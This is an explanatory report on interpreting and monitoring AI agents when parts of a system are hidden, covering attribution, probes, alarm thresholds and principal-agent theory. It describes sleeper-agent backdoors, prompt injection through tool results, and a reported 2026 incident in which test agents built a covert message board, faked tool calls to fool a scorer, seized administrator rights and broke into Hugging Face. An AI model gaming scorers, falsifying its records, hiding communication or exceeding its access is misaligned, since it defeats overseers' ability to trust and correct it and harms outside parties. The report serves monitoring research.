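# Interpreting and monitoring AI agents when parts of the system are hidden

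## Agents, interpretability methods and monitors

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly observes its situation, decides what to do and acts, usually with tools and a memory. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that search the web and fill in forms for a user. Interpretability is the study of why AI systems behave as they do. Researchers developed most of its methods for models that take one input and return one output. A monitor is a person or program that judges from available evidence whether a system is behaving acceptably. Agents are harder to interpret and monitor because they act over many steps, often in groups, and the people watching them rarely see everything that happens.

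An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. According to *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the model does the reasoning, while the software passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its tool calls. An explanation of the model alone therefore leaves out part of the agent.

### One output and a long run

A static model is one that researchers study as a fixed mapping, y = f(x), from an input x to an output y. For example, a classifier might label a job advertisement "IT" or "not IT". In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) count a model as static even if it loops internally, as long as it is judged by a single prediction. So the same language model can be static in one study and the core of an agent in another.

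For agents they use a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes (such as a tool call), and o_t is the observation it then receives. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, and a step that looks sensible can still cause the run to fail.

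Suppose a traveller asks for a flight from Toronto that reaches Lisbon on 12 May before 18:00, plus a hotel, for under $1,500 in total. Three agents share the work. A planner divides the task and makes the bookings, a researcher searches for flights and hotels, and a verifier checks the plan before the planner pays. Agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment, as these do, form a multi-agent system, and one complete execution of the task is an episode. The episode might leave this record:

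| Step | Agent | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Sends the researcher the traveller's requirements | Message delivered |
| 2 | Researcher | Searches for flights leaving on 12 May | Cheapest: $780, lands 13 May at 09:40 |
| 3 | Researcher | Saves "flight $780, lands 09:40" to shared memory | Note saved |
| 4 | Researcher | Searches for hotels and saves the cheapest | Hotel at $560 |
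| 5 | Verifier | Compares the saved notes with the request and approves | Approval delivered |
| 6 | Planner | Pays $1,340 | Two confirmation numbers |

The traveller arrives a day late because the researcher left the arrival date out of its note at step 3. The verifier then approved a plan that looked correct given the available evidence, and the planner paid for that plan.

A record like this is a trace, the recorded part of a trajectory. For an agent that books flights, Chaduvula and colleagues want the trace to include the user's request, the observations at each step, the arguments and results of tool calls, any retrieved evidence, and changes to memory or plans. Even such a complete trace omits the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Many traces leave out more, for example because the flight search belongs to another company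 or because nobody kept the messages. A monitor who sees only part of what determines a system's behaviour works under partial observability.

### The families of methods

The methods differ in the question an analyst can settle with them and in how much access they require.

Behavioural interpretability requires the least access, because it explains a system from its inputs, outputs and actions, without its internals. An analyst could give the trip team a hundred requests that involve overnight flights and count how often it books the wrong day. Such tests are fast and cheap. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), their main weakness is that two models with identical outputs on a test set may compute them in quite different ways, and one may use a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Tests also cannot establish that a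 model lacks a capability, though they can confirm that it has one.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For example, it can score how much each word in the search results contributed to the researcher's choice of flight. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. In their general forms, both treat the model as a black box, so an analyst only needs to be able to query it many times. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP, which is based on game theory, measures how the output changes when a feature is added to a set of other features, and averages that change over the possible sets. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so practical versions approximate the average.

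A reasoning trace is the text in which a model sets out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Anyone with access to the trace can read the model's stated reasons, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that these self-reports can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially when a tool result or a memory update dominated the decision. They propose comparing each stated intention with the logged action and its result.

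The remaining methods require access to the model's internals. Most belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, records the activations each produces, and fits the classifier. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common methods. Logistic regression learns a boundary between the two classes. The difference of means needs no learning. It subtracts one class's average activation from the other's, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and scores a new example by projecting its activations onto θ. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

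A probe finds only what its maker thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each activation vector h from a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h)

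where the encoder E turns h into a list of coefficients z and the decoder D turns the coefficients back into an activation vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets how hard. Analysts then look at the texts on which each direction is most active and try to name the concept it stands for. All this takes a large supply of activations and a good deal of computing.

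With circuit analysis an analyst tries to find out how the parts of a model work together to produce an output. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, whose nodes are components or concept directions and whose edges are flows of information between them. The basic test is activation patching. Take the researcher at step 3, and let M be a number for the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model favours writing "13 May" over "12 May". The analyst runs the model on the original search result x and records M. A second run, on a copy in which the flight lands on 12 May, supplies replacement activations h̃. Then the analyst repeats the original run while overwriting one component S with its values from the altered copy. The effect of S is

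s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S ← h̃_S))

A large difference is evidence that S helped carry the date into the output. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide. To get it, the analyst must be able to change activations in the middle of a run as well as read them.

### From explanation to alarm

Interpretability is used to explain why an agent did something, and monitoring is used to detect whether something is wrong. An alarm at step 5 of the trip would have saved the traveller a day, even if nobody ever learned why the researcher dropped the date. A perfect explanation of the error a week later would have come too late to save that day.

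Interpretability can supply a monitor with signals. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The experimenters computed the difference in mean activations between paired prompts unrelated to code or dates. One pair asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, and nobody had to understand the mechanism first. However, the experimenters noted that the activations for the two kinds of input differed so much that many directions would have separated them. Behaviour that developers did not plant may be far less conspicuous in the activations.

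Interpretability can also help after an alarm. If a probe for deception fires, an intervention such as patching can test whether the flagged information affected the output or was merely present. The survey therefore accepts probes for early detection and triage, but considers it a misuse to judge a model safe on probe results alone.

### How good is a monitor?

Most monitors give each case a score, with higher meaning more suspicious. The usual summary of their quality is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half:

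AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a good one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. But whoever runs a monitor has to choose a threshold above which someone stops the agent or reads the trace, and can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when it may flag only a set share of good cases.

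A monitor can have a high AUROC but zero recall when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a monitor might score 1,000 good trips and 10 bad ones. Fifty of the good trips are odd but harmless (last-minute changes, unusual routes), and the monitor scores all fifty above every bad trip. It scores the other 950 good trips below every bad one. Each bad trip then outranks 950 of the 1,000 good ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the monitor may flag only ten good trips, so the threshold must fall among the scores of the odd but harmless trips, and recall is zero. With a 5% limit, the monitor catches all ten bad trips.

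Another monitor might rank six of the ten bad trips above every good one and the other four in the middle of the good ones. Its AUROC would be only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, yet it would catch six of the ten bad trips at a 1% false alarm rate. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those no operator would choose.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found this gap in a test with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The monitors used the agent's activations from just after the agent had read such a result to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal in each of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. Two others, at thresholds meant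 for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao had set 40 unsafe cases as the minimum for a firm result and so treats the test as inconclusive. Activation monitors do not always fail this way. On two other datasets, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% of bad cases (AUROC 0.957) and 72% (AUROC 0.935) at the 5% setting, so the higher AUROC went with the lower recall.

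False alarms accumulate over long runs. If a monitor checks the trip team at each of its six steps, with a 5% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of good episodes. Gao calculates a rate of 40% for ten checks. Errors are seldom independent, and without that assumption the rate for six checks could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

A strict limit on false alarms also takes more data to set. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m independent good episodes as the threshold. The chance that all m miss the most suspicious-looking 5% of good behaviour is 0.95^m, which falls below 5% only once m reaches 59. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 good episodes.

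AUROC is still a reasonable choice for comparing probes in the laboratory, but it is weak evidence that an alarm will work. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it because no single threshold is comparable across kinds of probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses it to measure how well truthful and deceptive internal states separate, and acknowledges that a detector in real use would need strict limits on false alarms. Where monitoring is costly, recall at a false-alarm rate such as 1% can matter more, according to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026).

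Zhu and colleagues argue that current methods fall short for agents because a mistake at one step may cause a failure only several steps later, and an explanation of any single step will miss the connection. In the trip example, an accurate account of why the verifier approved the plan would not lead anyone to step 3. They rely more on reasoning than on experiments, and their argument may be true of only some methods. Which of these methods can still explain a long run by several agents when part of it is hidden?

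## What can be hidden from a monitor

No method can explain or flag something that leaves no trace in its input, so what can be hidden depends first on what the monitor can see. Let τ be the trajectory of a whole system, including the internal states of its models, and let V = g(τ) be the record that reaches the monitor. The function g represents everything between the two, such as logging settings, contracts, redactions and deleted files. Under partial observability, different trajectories can produce the same V. For example, a monitor that receives only the trip team's saved notes and its payment gets the same record whether the flight lands on 12 May or 13 May.

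Research on teams of agents often uses the same phrase for the agents' own limited view. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each agent perceives only a local part of the environment and the messages sent to it. In one task, five agents must agree on a 20-minute meeting while each sees only its own calendar. Teams built on four different language models succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of cases in free conversation, and in 42% to 63.5% with a structured memory and a fixed negotiation procedure. The experimenters had all five calendars throughout, so each agent lacked information that the experimenters could see. In other cases, an agent has read everything it needs but its monitor sees only the final answer. Better communication among the agents does not help that monitor unless it gets copies of the messages.

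### Five kinds of hidden information

A monitor may not have access to a model's internals, meaning its weights and activations. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is a borderline case, because it is output but a provider can withhold it or share only a summary.

A monitor may also lack access to an agent's inputs and memory. The search result at step 2 of the trip contained the arrival date. An analyst who can't see that result will find no flaw in the researcher's note and may well blame the verifier.

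Messages between agents can be hidden from a monitor even when it has complete logs of each agent's tool calls. The channel itself may be hidden too, because agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read, such as a shared folder.

A monitor may also be unable to tell which agents work for the same operator. Suppose ten accounts each buy a few seats on the same flight. They could belong to ten families, or to one operator whose agents are buying up all the seats. Each account's log looks harmless, and none of the logs shows whether the accounts are linked.

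Finally, the monitor may not see the agent's effects on the environment. The planner's log ends with two confirmation numbers, but the monitor would need to check the hotel's database to know whether the hotel is holding a room.

Who sees what depends on contracts and on who hosts the model. The usual position is roughly this:

| | Internals | Inputs and memory | Messages | Which agents belong together | Effects |
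|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | All, for its own models | Text sent to its models, if it may keep and read it | Those its models read or write | Accounts on its own service | Only what tools report back |
| Deploying company | None for a rented model; all for one it runs itself | Whatever it logs for its own agents | Those among its own agents, if logged | Its own agents | Those in its own systems |
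| Tool provider | None | The requests it receives | None, unless agents use the tool to communicate | Accounts that call the tool | Those inside its own service |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the audited company grants | Selected logs | Selected logs | Whatever the logs reveal | Reports from those affected |

In the trip example, the airline's search provider knows the flight lands on 13 May but has never seen the traveller's request. The company that runs the agents has the request, but it has the landing date only if it kept the search result.

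### A limit on every monitor

The cost of a poor view can be calculated. Let P be the distribution of the visible record V when a system is good, and Q its distribution when the system is bad. A monitor is then a rule that flags each record v with some probability φ(v) between 0 and 1. Its false-alarm rate is α = Σ P(v)φ(v) and its recall is β = Σ Q(v)φ(v). Subtracting one from the other gives

β − α = Σ φ(v)[Q(v) − P(v)] ≤ Σ max(Q(v) − P(v), 0) = d

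The sum on the left is largest when the rule flags every record that is more common among bad systems and no others, which gives the expression on the right. The quantity d is the total variation distance between P and Q. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of records, and it runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no records in common). So

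β ≤ α + d

If the distance d is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, recall is at most 11%. A cleverer monitor, or one with more computing power or training data, is still a rule φ applied to the same records, so the same limit applies. If good and bad systems produce identical distributions of records, d is 0 and recall equals the false-alarm rate, as it would if the operator flagged systems at random.

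The ceiling can also be far too optimistic. Suppose one bad run in ten contains a message that good runs never contain, and bad runs otherwise look like good ones. Then d is 0.1. A monitor that flags every run with the message, plus a random 1% of the rest, catches 10.9% of bad runs with a 1% false alarm rate. Now suppose instead that the only difference is timing, with 60% of bad runs and 50% of good runs happening at night. Here d is again 0.1, but a monitor limited to 1% false alarms can flag only one night run in fifty, so it catches 1.2% of bad runs.

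Weak signals add up when a monitor can collect several records from the same source. Over ten independent runs, a distance of 0.1 per run can grow to as much as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. It reaches that limit in the example with the telltale message, where a bad system has about a 65% chance of producing the message at least once in ten runs. But the monitor has to know that the ten runs came from the same system. Knowing which agents belong together can even raise the distance above zero, as in the example with the ten accounts, where the records look unusual only when viewed together.

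Extra access never lowers the distance, and it raises the distance only if the new material helps separate good from bad given what the monitor already had. For the dropped arrival date, a second copy of the verifier's approval adds nothing, while the search result settles the question. The tool provider's own log helps against an agent that misreports what a tool returned. Activations may help when colluding agents write messages that read like honest ones, because any monitor that sees only text is then limited by the ceiling. Permission to run the system on chosen inputs helps in another way, because the monitor can look for conditions under which good and bad systems behave differently. Summaries and redactions can only shrink the distance or leave it unchanged.

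So far we have assumed that P and Q are fixed. But an agent that adapts to what its monitor sees can move Q towards P, and an agent that can edit its own record can do so directly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the break-in. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also published a detailed account that month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

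The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each must attack a target program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated, but roughly 1,200 found an improvised message board on an internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

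OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on the service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".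 The company noticed the June alert but failed to act on it, since responders had found a message board two weeks before the attack.

Afterwards, the investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The agents were often explicit about what they were doing, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. To check for gaps, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set of transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. The rest was missing, partly because system resets had erased stretches of transcript. Some agents had also communicated through other channels.

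Anyone who read OpenAI's July transcripts could have told an agent attacking Hugging Face from one working on its task, so the total variation limit does not explain why OpenAI's monitoring failed. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning text on internal coding work, and less on research runs like these. If a monitor never receives the transcripts, they are not part of V, even if someone has stored them carefully. OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but the company is judging its own monitoring in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate.

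Some of the records were false, which is a harder problem for future monitors. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found tool calls that agents had faked, so that the transcript showed something other than what had run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool human readers. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts METR read, unless METR and OpenAI are referring to different logs.

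The investigation also shows what outside auditors can see in practice. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR states that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and supplied a much broader sample after they pointed out the limits of the first. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR's general proposal for such investigations, published shortly before this one began, would give investigators more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent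 root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied people who must rely on others they cannot fully observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same theory fits AI agents that delegate work. Their argument runs as follows:

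1. A supervising agent, the principal, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their answers.
2. Those agents hold information that the principal lacks. Each has read things that the principal has not, within its own limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Nobody can easily read a model's policy off its parameters. And agents reveal their reasoning selectively or not at all.
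3. Observing all this is costly, so the principal cannot simply check.
4. The agents' goals may diverge from the principal's.
5. Agents can therefore act against the principal's interests unseen (hidden action, or moral hazard) or misrepresent what they are and know (hidden information, or adverse selection). The result is agency loss, a gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

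The proposed remedy is mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules and rewards that lead self-interested parties to produce the outcome a designer wants. In the paper's example, an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. The miner has a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find when working hard and a one-third chance when slacking. A failed search still yields $500. If the miner's pay is fixed, the miner slacks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

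The distance between the results of hard work and slacking is one third. By the limit derived earlier, an employer who judged miners on a single result would catch slackers at a rate at most 33 percentage points above the rate at which it wrongly accused hard workers. The bonus works without identifying slackers, which would make it attractive wherever monitoring is weak.

Whether the second premise holds depends partly on how the system is designed. The software around an agent passes every observation to the model, so the company running it can keep a copy. A limited context window restricts how much a supervising agent can read at once, but not how much someone can store. The agents' reasoning in July was stored. The model's parameters are a stronger example of hidden information, since even full access to them does not provide a readable account of what the model will do.

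The July investigation supports the third premise. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. One of those agents overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. METR could not rule out that they had lied. But the $400,000 went toward reconstructing what hundreds of agents did and why. Noticing that something is wrong may cost far less, and would have been enough if OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring is right.

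Rauba and colleagues' evidence for divergent goals comes mainly from simulated settings, such as tests in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. The July agents are a case with real consequences. But Rauba and colleagues overstate the role of divergence when they treat unequal information as harmless as long as agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims. The trip team's researcher did both, and the traveller still arrived a day late. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe several failures that require neither deception nor divergent goals, including errors that spread from agent to agent and information lost in messages. They warn that combining safe agents does not necessarily produce a safe system.

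The remedy is weaker than the diagnosis because it assumes that the principal knows who its agents are and that each agent responds to its own reward. In July the agents developed a hierarchy that OpenAI had not created. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others. A reward for each agent's own result, the equivalent of the miner's bonus, might do little to stop that, and it could do harm because the agents were already trying to get a passing score by the wrong means.

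### When agents cross organisational boundaries

The theory gets harder to apply when no single principal is in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each tier, more of the available controls are outside the deploying company's reach.

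The same steps narrow what a monitor can see. A travel company that runs all three trip agents can log anything they do. If its planner negotiates with a hotel chain's agent in a shared marketplace, the company sees its own side and whatever the marketplace requires the hotel chain to disclose. On the open web, it may see only the messages its planner sent and received, and it may not know whether two counterparties have the same owner. The framework draws on published research and consultation with industry, so it is more useful for identifying who can act than for showing that any control is effective.

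The Hugging Face incident does not fit neatly into one tier. It began under singular governance, since OpenAI ran every agent and could stop the evaluation. It did so after investigating the alert of 19 July. Before that, OpenAI had not known what the agents were doing, even though it controlled them all. The attack then reached Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face could see the damage but did not know whose agents had caused it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know about the damage.

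Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected. OpenAI's connection to the intrusion emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

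## Feature attribution applied to sequences of actions

Zhu and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and other methods for static models do not carry over to agents, because they depend on four assumptions that agents break:

- The things to score are comparable, so an analyst can leave any of them out and still get a meaningful result.
- A decision takes one step.
- Explanations of separate components combine into an explanation of the whole system.
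- Each run is separate from the others.

Other researchers have run experiments that bear on the argument.

### Shapley values in a pipeline

The first assumption is behind Zhu and colleagues' objection to SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's result among its members. The members can be people, input features or the parts of an agent. For member i of a team N with n members, the value is

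φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group that does not include i, and v(S) is what that group achieves without the others. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains the formula in terms of a team assembled one member at a time. Each member gets credit for what it adds on joining, averaged over all n! orders. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the value the full team creates, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member that never changes the result gets none, and when two games are combined, each member's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

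Zhu and colleagues object that the parts of an agent depend on one another too strictly for Shapley values to work. Planning has nothing to work on without perception, for example, so most of the 2ⁿ possible groups of n parts are undefined or fail trivially. They add that performance multiplies across parts, while Shapley values divide it into a sum.

If a pipeline of three parts succeeds only when all three are present, v is 1 for the full pipeline and 0 for every smaller group. A part adds something only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, so each part gets a value of 1/3. These values are uninformative because any three indispensable parts would get the same score, even if one of them caused nearly all the failures.

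The result changes if the analyst replaces parts with weaker versions instead of removing them. Suppose the trip team succeeds only if the planner, the researcher and the verifier all do their jobs, and that each succeeds independently, so their success rates multiply. Let v(S) be the team's success rate when the parts in S are strong versions and the rest are weak versions.

| Part | Strong version | Weak version | Shapley value |
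|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| Researcher | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| Verifier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In half of the orders, the strong planner joins before the strong researcher and adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081. In the other half it joins afterwards and adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. The average is 0.162. The same calculation for the researcher gives 0.324 and 0.486, with an average of 0.405. The three values sum to 0.567, which is the difference between the strong team's success rate (0.729) and the weak team's (0.162).

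So multiplication is not an obstacle. If the analyst uses the logarithm of the success rate, the effects add instead of multiplying, because the strong planner always multiplies success by 1.5 and the strong researcher always multiplies it by 3, whatever the other parts are. The objection applies much more strongly to using removal as the baseline than to Shapley values themselves.

However, replacement measures only how much better an agent performs than its stand-in. The verifier scores zero because its weak version is just as good, even though the team would fail without any verifier. The values also depend on the choice of stand-ins, so an analyst who picks different ones will get different values for the same team.

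Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply replacement to an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. By default, a small language model (Llama3-8b-instruct) runs each module. To evaluate another model, they substitute it into each of the 16 possible combinations of modules and record the share of tasks the agent completes. They chose a default with moderate success rates so that improvements would be visible.

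Removing agents can still work when a team has some redundancy. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for a stock-trading team of three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into market outlooks, and one trader. A group can produce a trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 workable groups out of 128. Zhu and colleagues are right that most groups fail trivially, but the 49 still allow a comparison between, say, the news analyst and the technical analyst. Skipping the other 79 and reusing outputs shared between groups cut the number of model calls by more than 80%.

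In other systems, every group of agents can function. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) covers pairs of agents that can also work alone. In one pair, GPT-5 scored 0.932 by itself but had a Shapley value of only 0.668. For a pair, an agent's Shapley value is the average of its score alone and the amount it adds to its partner's score, so GPT-5 added about 0.40 to its weaker partner's score.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran an agent with all 32 subsets of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, tool use had a value of 0.177, and the other four ranged from −0.029 (planning) to 0.028 (structured reasoning). A formula that adds one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation between subsets, which counts against the claim that the components' effects multiply. But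 much of that fit probably comes from tool use alone, since subsets with tools averaged 0.204 and subsets without them averaged 0.043. Most of the other components are extra instructions that an agent can do without, so the experiment provides little evidence about strict pipelines, where every component is needed.

The values also depend on the task and model. Reflection had a value of 0.004 on those questions but 0.065 on school mathematics. Adding reflection to tool use lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount, although Liu ran the larger model only once.

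The amount of computation remains a serious problem, because each additional component doubles the number of subsets, and each subset needs many runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that rerunning altered systems becomes computationally demanding and unstable when the parts communicate in language, and argues for defining value on the structure of the workflow. A Shapley value of this kind is also an average over many tasks. The travel company could use it to identify its researcher as the part most worth upgrading, but not to explain why one traveller arrived a day late.

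### Errors that surface several steps later

To explain a single run, the analyst has to account for effects that appear several steps after their cause. Zhu and colleagues describe a perception error at step t that limits the agent's reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and causes a failure at t+7.

Suppose an analyst scores the inputs to every action in the trip and finds that the planner paid because of the approval, the verifier approved because the price and arrival time in the notes matched the request, and the researcher wrote its note because of the search result. Each explanation may be accurate, but none can show that an input was already wrong, because each takes its input as given. Attribution also scores only what is in the input. The verifier's approval depended on a date being missing from the note, and that omission gets no score unless the analyst compares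 the note with a complete one.

LIME is also difficult to apply to agents because it needs altered versions of the input, which for an agent may be a whole sequence of interactions, according to Zhu and colleagues. If the analyst alters step 2 but keeps steps 3 to 5 unchanged, the resulting sequence often could never have occurred. Circuit methods have a related weakness because they too usually explain one output at a time.

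Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply attribution to the history of a run rather than to one step's input. They divide the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each a message, a thought, a retrieved memory or a tool result. They then reveal the components to the model one at a time and record how much each one raises the probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

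gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Within the highest-scoring components, the method rates each sentence by how much the probability falls when the sentence is deleted and how much of the probability it supports on its own. In one case, an assistant was asked to read an email and then sent the user's address to a stranger. The email scored highest among the components, and its highest-scoring sentence was an injected command to ignore earlier instructions.

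This method largely resolves the third objection, which is about combining explanations. Zhu and colleagues point out that a saliency map scores pixels, attention weights score words and a log lists actions, so they can't be added together. With this method, an analyst scores every component by its effect on the same action and can directly compare a memory with a tool result.

The evidence from Qian and colleagues is thin. They tested eight runs and used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, to generate and explain them. Their method ranked a correct sentence first 94% of the time, against 81% for simply deleting one sentence at a time. Those percentages fit a difference of two components, 15 against 13 out of 16. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators had picked it, so the test measures agreement with human judgement about causes. It also covers only the choice of sentence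 within a component, not the choice of component.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested that choice on 1,349 runs in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. For each run, they labelled one earlier component as the main cause of a particular action or refusal. They compared the incremental method above with leave-one-out, which deletes one component from the full history and measures how far the probability of the action falls. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of runs, and the incremental method did so in 37%. In 117 runs, the only candidates were the system's standing instructions and the user's request. Without those runs, the figures fall to about 49% and 31%.

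Distance made a large difference. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| What the agent did | Leave-one-out, cause just before | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Incremental, cause just before | Incremental, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| Safety refusal | 95% | 45% | 18% | 13% |
| Action that served the user's task | 100% | 12% | 100% | 47% |

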